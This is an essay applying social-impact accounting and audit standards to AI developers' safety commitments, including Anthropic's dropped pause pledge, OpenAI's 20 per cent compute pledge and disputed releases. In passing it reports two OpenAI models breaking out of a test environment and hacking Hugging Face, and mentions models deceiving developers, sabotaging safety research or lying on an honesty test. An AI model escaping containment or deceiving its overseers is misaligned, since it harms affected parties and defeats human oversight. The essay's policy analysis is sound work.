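# Auditing AI developers' safety commitments with the methods of social-impact accounting

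## What social enterprises measure and what AI developers promise

A social enterprise is a business that exists mainly to do some social good and earns its income by selling goods or services. A typical example is a bakery that trains unemployed people and then hires them. The bakery's accounts show its profit, but not whether the trainees are better off or whether the bakery is the reason. Since the 1990s, social enterprises and their funders have been developing methods to answer those questions, under the name of impact measurement. Developers of advanced AI now face a similar problem. Accountants can measure a developer's revenue to the dollar, but outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether it keeps its safety commitments, which are public promises about how it will limit the harm its models could do.

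### The second bottom line

The European Commission's *Social enterprises* defines a social enterprise as a business that aims for social impact rather than profit for its owners, and that uses its profits mainly towards that aim. The definition does not depend on legal form. Some social enterprises are cooperatives or private companies, and many are charities or foundations. They train and employ people with disabilities, provide health care and childcare, work to revive poor districts, or do other work ranging from recycling to amateur sport.

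An ordinary business has one bottom line, the profit or loss at the foot of its income statement. A business with a double bottom line also accepts judgement by a measure of social benefit. Clark, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2004), in *Double Bottom Line Project Report*, apply the term to ventures that "strive to achieve measurable social and financial outcomes". People in the field often call the second result a "return to society". The phrase comes from investing, where the arithmetic is simple: someone who puts in $100 and gets back $108 has earned 8 per cent. A job-training scheme has no such unit until somebody chooses one. (Social return on investment, or SROI, is the best-known attempt, and it works by putting a money value on social outcomes.)

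The idea that companies owe something to people other than their shareholders is older than the attempt to measure it. Howard Bowen's book *Social Responsibilities of the Businessman* appeared in 1953, and a movement for corporate social responsibility, largely concerned with how companies should behave, grew in the 1960s. The double bottom line added a demand for social results that could be reported alongside profit. An early use of the term is in a 1996 book on non-profit businesses by Jed Emerson and Fay Twersky.

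In *The Nature of Returns*, Emerson (2000) went on to reject investors' common assumption that any gain in social value reduces financial return. He called this a false choice and proposed "blended value" in its place. On this view, every organisation creates economic and social value together, whether or not it seeks a profit, and investors should look for the largest combination of them. Emerson (2003) extended the idea to the environment in *The Blended Value Proposition*. His standard example was the charitable foundation. Foundations typically put 5 per cent of their assets into grants for social ends and invested the other 95 per cent purely for financial return, according to Arrillaga-Andreessen and Chang (2007) in *Blended Value*. Emerson wanted them to consider their mission when investing the 95 per cent as well.

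The argument depended on measuring social value, and Emerson acknowledged that the field had few ways to do it. He called his colleagues' belief that social value is beyond measurement a "partial truth" that persisted because the field had been "intellectually lazy". He also criticised managers who defended weak programmes by citing good intentions. But he conceded that a charity could count the units of service it delivered without knowing what they were worth, and that nobody had a common unit for comparing different kinds of social value. His diagrams plot economic value against social value, each on an axis from −1 to +1, but he admitted that no one yet knew what a unit of "one" was worth.

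Four years later, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, Clark and her colleagues interviewed funders and catalogued nine methods then in use for measuring social impact. The University of California published their findings in 2004 (the "2004 Berkeley report"). Financial reporting rests on generally accepted accounting principles, but Clark and her colleagues wrote that a "comparable standard for social impact accounting does not yet exist". They thought this had practical consequences. Many of the ventures they studied ended up being judged on money alone, even where a social goal had attracted the investors and shaped how the business was run.

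They also found that business people and social scientists used the same words for different things, so they defined a shared set of terms, using an after-school programme as the example. Outputs are results that the organisation can count for itself, such as how many children enrol and how many drop out. Outcomes are the changes it wants to bring about, such as better school results. Impact is the part of the outcome that would not have happened anyway. To measure it, a researcher needs a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The most reliable way to get one is to assign children at random to the programme or to a comparison group. If 70 per cent of the enrolled children and 60 per cent of the comparison group reach the expected reading level, the organisation can truthfully report the 70 per cent, but the programme's impact is 10 percentage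 points.

Random assignment is expensive, and Clark and colleagues found a similar trade-off between cost and credibility across the methods they catalogued. Cheap and simple methods had little credibility with third parties, while the credible ones took more money, expertise and time, and in some settings investors could not use them at all. The report describes the field as it was in 2004. Impact investors have since agreed on shared lists of indicators, but they still have no single system with the standing that accepted accounting principles have in finance.

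### What an audit does

Accounting principles give a financial auditor a standard to judge against. For example, a software company might sell a one-year subscription for $1,200 on 1 October, with the customer paying in full that day. The auditor needs those principles to judge how much revenue the company had earned by 31 December.

The audit begins with a claim by the company's managers, who state the year's revenue in the annual accounts and take responsibility for the figure. The auditor checks this claim against criteria, which are benchmarks that everyone accepts in advance. Accounting standards treat a subscription as earned while the company provides the service, so three months out of twelve, or $300, belongs to this year. The other $900 is a liability, because the company still owes the customer nine months of service. To gather evidence, the auditor reads the contract, finds the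 payment on the bank statement and checks that the service started in October. She cannot do this for every sale, so she tests a sample, and she may write to some customers directly so that she doesn't depend wholly on the company's records.

The auditor must also be independent, meaning that she works outside the company and has no financial stake in the outcome. She gives a conclusion, which is a written opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects under the standards. "Material" means large enough to affect a reader's decision, so a $40 error in a large company's accounts would not be material.

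This kind of work is called assurance. The financial audit is its most familiar form, and practitioners offer it at more than one level of confidence. None of the listed parts is specific to money. Accountants already give assurance on greenhouse-gas emissions, for example, which managers report in tonnes.

Two features of the procedure are important when auditors apply it outside finance. First, the auditor's conclusion depends on the criteria as well as the evidence. Without the rule on subscriptions, two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and one could accept $1,200 while the other insisted on $300, with neither making a mistake. Most social enterprises in 2004 lacked criteria that would settle such a disagreement. Second, the conclusion is narrow. An auditor who signs a company's accounts has not said that the company is well run or that it will survive the year. Similarly,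 an auditor could correctly confirm that an AI developer had kept a promise that was too weak to protect anybody.

### What AI developers promise

Most safety commitments appear in a safety framework, a policy where a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first came out that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2025, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

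METR compared the twelve documents and found that all of them describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities. These counts don't show whether the companies did what they wrote. The documents are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets each developer define its own thresholds.

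The promises themselves concern resources, procedure, danger thresholds or disclosure, and an auditor would have to treat each of these differently.

A promise about resources commits money, people or computing power to safety. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's plans for when AI can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Among other things, Anthropic undertakes to "resource and complete" significant "moonshot" projects in security, meaning ambitious research into protecting its systems from the best-funded attackers, but it names no amount. An auditor could establish that Anthropic had paid for some projects, but would then have to decide what counts as significant.

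Promises about procedure are easier to check. Anthropic says that roughly once a year it will commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. An auditor need only establish whether that review took place. Anthropic also says the review covers compliance with procedure and "not substantive outcomes". In the Berkeley vocabulary, the reviewer looks at activities and outputs.

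A danger threshold is a developer's promise to take certain precautions if a model becomes able to do a certain thing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches its "High" level of capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. According to the text that METR quotes, a model reaches the High level for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. An evaluator of an after-school programme makes the same counterfactual comparison, but to measure benefit rather than harm.

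Other developers word their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and an update to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026. In the frameworks METR reviewed, Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI describes thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". An auditor could tell if Meta broke its promise, but it is hard to see what would count as a breach by xAI.

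OpenAI has already acted on its threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, soon after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, the company determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run, and extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. These steps were expensive, and they count against the view that safety frameworks are only publicity. But this account comes from OpenAI, which also judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, decided which safeguards were sufficient, and announced in the same post that it would revise the framework.

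The remaining kind of promise is disclosure. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will continue to publish its safety findings with each frontier model release. Anthropic instead promises its main disclosure, a Risk Report, every three to six months. A reader can easily check a report's date, but its accuracy is harder to check, particularly where the company has removed passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. Anthropic intends to have outside reviewers read fuller versions and comment in public. It calls the arrangement an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Much the same was true of social enterprises when Clark and her colleagues wrote about them in 2004.

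### Legal form, and the two questions

Some of these companies have also written a social purpose into their legal form. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic is one, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) gives its full name as "Anthropic PBC". OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a PBC in October 2025, under the control of a non-profit foundation. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation, as is Meta. xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation and gave up that status the following year.

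It is not obvious that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) makes much difference to safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has outside reviewers grade developers' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked the two PBCs first and second, with a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI. Google DeepMind also got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index covers nine companies, which is too few to separate the effect of legal form from everything else that distinguishes them. The grades are also not an audit, because the reviewers apply the institute's own indicators and do not test claims the companies have made.

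According to the same Future of Life Institute index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

This raises two separate questions. Can a safety measure be audited the way the $300 of subscription revenue can? Would an audited measure change what a developer does when safety conflicts with profit?

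The Berkeley report gives some reason to hope that credible social measures can influence decisions. If investors fell back on financial results because they had no credible social ones, a credible figure might change what they decide. But Anthropic, explaining its change of policy, argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be less safe as a result. A developer that reasons this way could fully accept an auditor's finding that its model is dangerous and still go ahead.

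## How commercial pressure displaces safety commitments

A developer's safety work can shrink simply because investors and customers can measure and reward revenue more easily than safety, even if nobody at the developer has decided that safety matters less. Economists call this crowding out, the loss of effort or resources for one goal because people measure and reward another more strongly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

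### The multitask model

In economics, a principal, such as a company's owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, to act for her. Economists used to model agents who usually had a single job, and they mainly studied risk, since pay that depends on results motivates the agent but also exposes him to luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled an agent with several jobs at once. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores drills them for the test and spends less time encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing.

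In the model, the owner cannot see the manager's effort directly, only results that mix effort with random error. Some tasks give much clearer results than others. She pays him a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result. He dislikes risk and wants compensation for bearing it. He would do some work without any bonus. The more he does of one task, the harder each further hour on the other becomes.

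A small case with invented numbers shows what follows. A manager puts *a* units of effort into revenue and *s* units into safety, where effort can stand for staff time, computing power or weeks of delay. This costs him a²/2 + s²/2 + as/2, and the last term is what makes the tasks compete. The owner measures revenue exactly and pays *p* for each unit of effort that goes into it. She cannot measure safety, so she pays nothing for it, but the manager cares about safety and values each unit at 6. He adds effort to each task until the next unit costs him as much as it brings:

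p = a + s/2

6 = s + a/2

The solution is a = (4p − 12)/3 and s = 8 − 2p/3, so safety effort falls as the revenue rate rises.

| Pay per unit of revenue effort | Effort on revenue | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

The manager values a unit of safety at 6 in every row. At the highest rate he still does no safety work, because he is already working so hard on revenue that the burden of any more effort would exceed 6.

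An obvious remedy is to measure safety and pay for it as well. At a revenue rate of 9, a bonus of 1.5 per unit of measured safety raises safety effort from 2 to 4, while revenue effort falls only from 8 to 7. If the owner values a unit of revenue effort at 9 and a unit of safety at 3, the owner and manager together gain 4.5 after the cost of effort. But a noisy measure will sometimes give a careful manager a bad score and a careless one a good score. The bonus then depends partly on luck, and the manager wants compensation for that risk. In the model, this compensation is half the product of his aversion to risk, the variance of the measure and the square of the bonus. If aversion times variance is 12, a bonus of 1.5 requires compensation of 13.5, three times the gain. With revenue pay still at 9, the owner's best choice is a bonus of only 0.3, which raises safety effort from 2 to 2.4. With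 a perfect measure, the owner would pay a bonus of 3 and safety effort would rise to 6.

Safety also involves several tasks, which creates a difficulty beyond noise. If the owner pays for scores on safety tests, the manager has a reason to drop safety work that no test detects and do more of the work that raises the scores, just as a teacher paid for students' test scores has a reason to teach to the test.

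Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is to reward the measurable task less. An owner who cannot measure safety does best here by cutting the revenue rate from 9 to 7.5, which gives 6 units of effort on revenue and 3 on safety. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

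This answer is hard to apply to an AI developer. In the model, a single owner values both tasks and sets all the pay. A developer's revenue comes from many customers choosing between competing products, and much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. No one in this arrangement can cut the rate from 9 to 7.5.

### Pressure from rivals

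Competition tends to push the rate up. If customers move to whichever developer has the best model, a month's delay costs a developer more revenue than it would cost a monopolist. In the example, a rise in the rate from 6 to 9 halves safety effort at a company whose managers care about safety as much as before. To keep safety effort at 4 through conviction alone, the managers would have to value each unit at 7.5 instead of 6. Their rivals face the same choice, so every company may end up doing less safety work without any of them gaining a lead.

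Executives describe the problem in similar terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could increase the risk of serious harm. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei had acknowledged in February that his company struggles to balance safety with profits. When Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), it warned that without such a law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's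 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

These statements are weaker evidence than they appear, because a company that says it has no choice is also excusing itself. But two outsiders, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had already predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power, who fund training runs costing billions of dollars, would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher thinks that events have supported this prediction. Her *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* discusses the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies.

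### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each danger threshold to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies and found other reductions. Anthropic had committed to protecting its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against theft by states. It now only recommends that level of security for the whole industry. It also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will produce an "affirmative case" that it has made the risks acceptable. The safeguards already in use,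 known as ASL-3, remain. In return, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades itself.

The old commitment was also less firm than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

Besides the argument about rivals, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that a company could not provide some of the stronger safeguards alone. It cited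 a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest security level it defines as "currently not possible".

The account of Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, is closer to the multitask model. The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if a model was found to have crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that this could have been "extremely damaging to the company" while doing the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is a more serious problem than the random measurement errors in the multitask model, because the people doing the measuring worked for the company that a pause or slowdown could have damaged, so any errors were likely to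 favour it.

Karnofsky also reports something like the teacher's problem within safety work. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures for protecting model weights, and he worries that it neglected the many "unsexy" small improvements that help against a wide range of threats. But he credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) than they would otherwise have been. That goal was specific and proved achievable, and people across the company worked towards it. So a safety target can draw effort away from revenue, at least when meeting it doesn't threaten the business.

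Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with the company. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the new policy for about a year, so the dispute is unlikely to be the main cause, although the timing fits. In the same article, Chris Painter, a director of METR, welcomed the new reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, where a company without fixed limits keeps finding reasons for the next step.

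### Releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI

Anthropic changed its rules openly. The Midas Project's other cases concern whether companies followed the rules they had.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model released in February 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain the model had reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may also have broken the law, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

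Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected the allegation. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its proxy tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

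OpenAI published its clarification of the rule in the safety report for the model in question, when the stricter reading would have required more work before release. That timing counts against OpenAI, although an unclear rule alone would not be evidence of dishonesty. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the wording beforehand.

The question came up again in July, when two newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. They reportedly operated independently for days. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean …* that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the lessons. The incident shows how soon OpenAI's reading of the framework stopped being enough to excuse it from the safeguards,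 although it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same autonomy five months earlier.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may well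 have tested the model properly, but outsiders could not check this during that week.

xAI had committed itself to a number. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a model which acts on its own poses a greater risk of escaping control, so the exception points the wrong way. xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49 per cent.

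In all three cases the company adopted the interpretation that allowed it to release the model. The multitask model would predict this, although none of the cases includes direct evidence of motive. The Midas Project looks for breaches and does not count releases where companies followed their frameworks without dispute, so its findings cannot show how common the problem is.

### Costly decisions and paying customers

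On 21 October 2026, replying to criticism from Calvin, Amodei argued that Anthropic had put safety ahead of commercial gain. He listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been commercially costly but had made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes several of them. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready for general release. Amodei estimated that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited Anthropic's role in passing SB 53 and its biological safeguards, which are strict enough that biologists joke about them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the list also included a refusal to sell to Chinese-based companies and a contribution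 of 5 per cent of stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions had significant downsides, but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to make them. Calvin listed nine items of his own, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, version 3 of the scaling policy, and the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53. He said that framework had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes gave the company flexibility it needed. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

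Amodei believes that his list far outweighs Calvin's, but there is no agreed way to weigh them, the same difficulty Emerson had with social value. Even if Amodei is right, a developer can make costly decisions for safety while commercial work crowds out some of its safety effort. At a revenue rate of 9, the manager in the example still makes a real sacrifice by putting 2 units of unpaid effort into safety, but he would put in twice as much at a rate of 6. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's two-week pause in August. These decisions do rule out the cruder theory that developers give up safety whenever it costs them money.

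Another objection is that safety and revenue need not compete. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large business customers. The multitask model can accommodate this by letting safety effort also bring in revenue. In the example above, a higher revenue rate increases safety effort once a unit of safety effort brings in more than half as much revenue as a unit of effort spent on revenue directly.

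This could easily be true of safety that customers notice, such as a model that behaves predictably and protects their data. It is less likely to be true of precautions against rare catastrophes, which mostly benefit people other than the customer. Amodei's own list supports the distinction, since he said that competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. A developer could therefore become safer in the ways its customers care about while neglecting the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address.

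### Crowding out or a change of judgement

Karnofsky presents version 3 as a correction of design flaws. He writes that good binding commitments were harder to write than he had expected, and that he never saw a unilateral pause as a main purpose of such policies. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. These arguments are serious, but people under commercial pressure can sincerely reach convenient conclusions, so their sincerity doesn't show whether the pressure caused the change. An outsider has to look for evidence that would differ depending on whether the cause was design flaws or commercial pressure.

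One way to distinguish a change of judgement from crowding out is to look at what prompted the change. A change of judgement should follow new evidence about the risks or the safeguards, whereas crowding out should appear as a commitment becomes expensive. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy fits both. The inconclusive biology results were new evidence, but Anthropic's leaders also thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, at which point the old policy would have required a pause. Karnofsky argues that it was better to revise the policy early than to abandon it at the last moment. OpenAI's clarification came much closer to the point where keeping the commitment would have been expensive.

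What happened to the resources also matters. If Anthropic moved staff from an unworkable security target to more useful safety work, that would support Karnofsky's account, whereas a fall in total safety resources would suggest crowding out. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because few commitments specify an amount. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power was an exception.

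A company's political activity is easier to observe. If a developer gives up a commitment because its rivals won't match it, the developer should want laws that bind those rivals. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less here than its own reasoning requires. Nate Soares (2026), writing as So8res, makes the criticism more strongly in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, arguing that anyone who builds a dangerous technology on the grounds that others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". Anthropic did support SB 53, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But it also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin argued that the bill would have made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

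Version 3 contains a more direct test. Anthropic promises that if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Rivalry would then no longer be a reason to go ahead. A delay would be good evidence that Anthropic dropped the pause for the reason it gave. If it found a new reason to continue, crowding out would be the better explanation. For now, however, Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead.

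## Writing a safety commitment that an auditor can check

To check whether Anthropic has a lead over its rivals, an auditor would need to know how large the lead must be and how to measure it. Most safety commitments raise similar questions, which the auditor has to settle before looking at any evidence. Accountants already have rules for deciding whether a claim is clear enough to audit.

### Five tests for the wording

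*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results. It requires criteria to pass five tests before an auditor can use them. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, defines the five tests. Relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help readers make decisions. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change the conclusion. Reliable criteria allow similarly qualified auditors to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria lead to conclusions that are clear to readers.

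The auditor applies these tests before she accepts the work. According to Ciferi's practitioners' guide, *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, she can presume that established criteria are suitable, but not criteria that the company wrote for itself. Sustainability reports raise the same difficulty, and South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, approved guidance on it in 2018 (*SAAEPS 1*). AI developers write their own safety frameworks, so an auditor would have to start by testing the wording.

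Several disputed promises would fail. xAI's honesty limit was incomplete because xAI could exempt coding models from it. OpenAI's rule on cyber safeguards was unreliable because OpenAI and the Midas Project reached opposite conclusions from the same text, and it was not neutral once OpenAI had clarified it with a release at stake. Anthropic's yearly review of its own procedures might be more complete, reliable and neutral, but it is less relevant to a reader who wants to know whether the models are dangerous.

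### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed OpenAI to dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. Further down, the same page worded the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

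Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI gave the team far less than that in its quarterly reviews of compute budgets, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

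Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and with Leike's public statement, so there is little doubt that the team was short of compute. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the final year. News reports of the promise also differed. The Decoder reported it as a share of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its readers could think the promise included chips OpenAI had yet to buy.

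The differences are large. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and that its capacity doubled every year after that:

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the final year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
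| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute in the final year, it could have been on schedule when it disbanded the team, and it has until July 2027 to keep its promise. The word "secured" is also unclear, because it could refer only to the chips OpenAI was already using or also include chips it had under contract.

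In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) cited the original announcement and Kahn's article. OpenAI answered that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, but it didn't say how much compute it had used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV reported. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* gave the figure as "up to 20%", which is a maximum rather than the minimum Altman had stated.

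The original announcement partly supports OpenAI, because it said the company expected many teams to contribute. But the compute was for controlling superintelligent AI, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could keep the promise without doing anything new. Altman's version also dropped the words "we've secured to date", which on a plain reading makes the promise much bigger. An auditor would not have known which compute to count or what total to divide it by.

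### Drafting a 10 per cent commitment

Suppose that a developer has promised to "devote significant resources to safety". A better promise would be "at least 10% of research compute goes to safety work this year". This gives an amount and a date, but it still leaves most of the questions that OpenAI's pledge left. A fuller draft might read:

> Between 1 January and 31 December, the company will use at least 10 per cent of its research compute for safety work, with at least 5 per cent in every quarter. Research compute means all the computing the company uses, on its own or rented chips, except computing that serves customers. The company will measure it in chip-hours, weighted by the performance of the chip. Safety work means projects whose main purpose is to understand or reduce severe risks from AI. The company will register each project and its purpose before work starts. Routine monitoring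 does not count, and the company will report it separately. The company will keep its usage logs, its project register and all requests for safety compute, including those it refuses, for five years. Only the board may change these terms. Any change will take effect the following year, and the company will publish the old wording, the reasons for the change and recalculated figures for past years.

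The denominator needs a definition because "research" has no settled meaning. In an economic model of how a developer divides its compute, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the word only to capabilities work and treats safety research and serving customers as separate categories. A developer might also argue that training its next big model is production. If it uses 500 units to serve customers, 300 for that training and 200 for experiments, 10 per cent of research compute is 50 units if the training counts as research and 20 if it doesn't. The draft counts the training so that the developer cannot shrink its obligation by relabelling experiments. It also weights compute by performance, which stops the developer from giving the safety teams its oldest chips.

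Developers can already produce figures of roughly this kind. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work. If the week was typical and Anthropic's definitions matched the draft's, the company would have to raise the share by two-thirds to reach 10 per cent.

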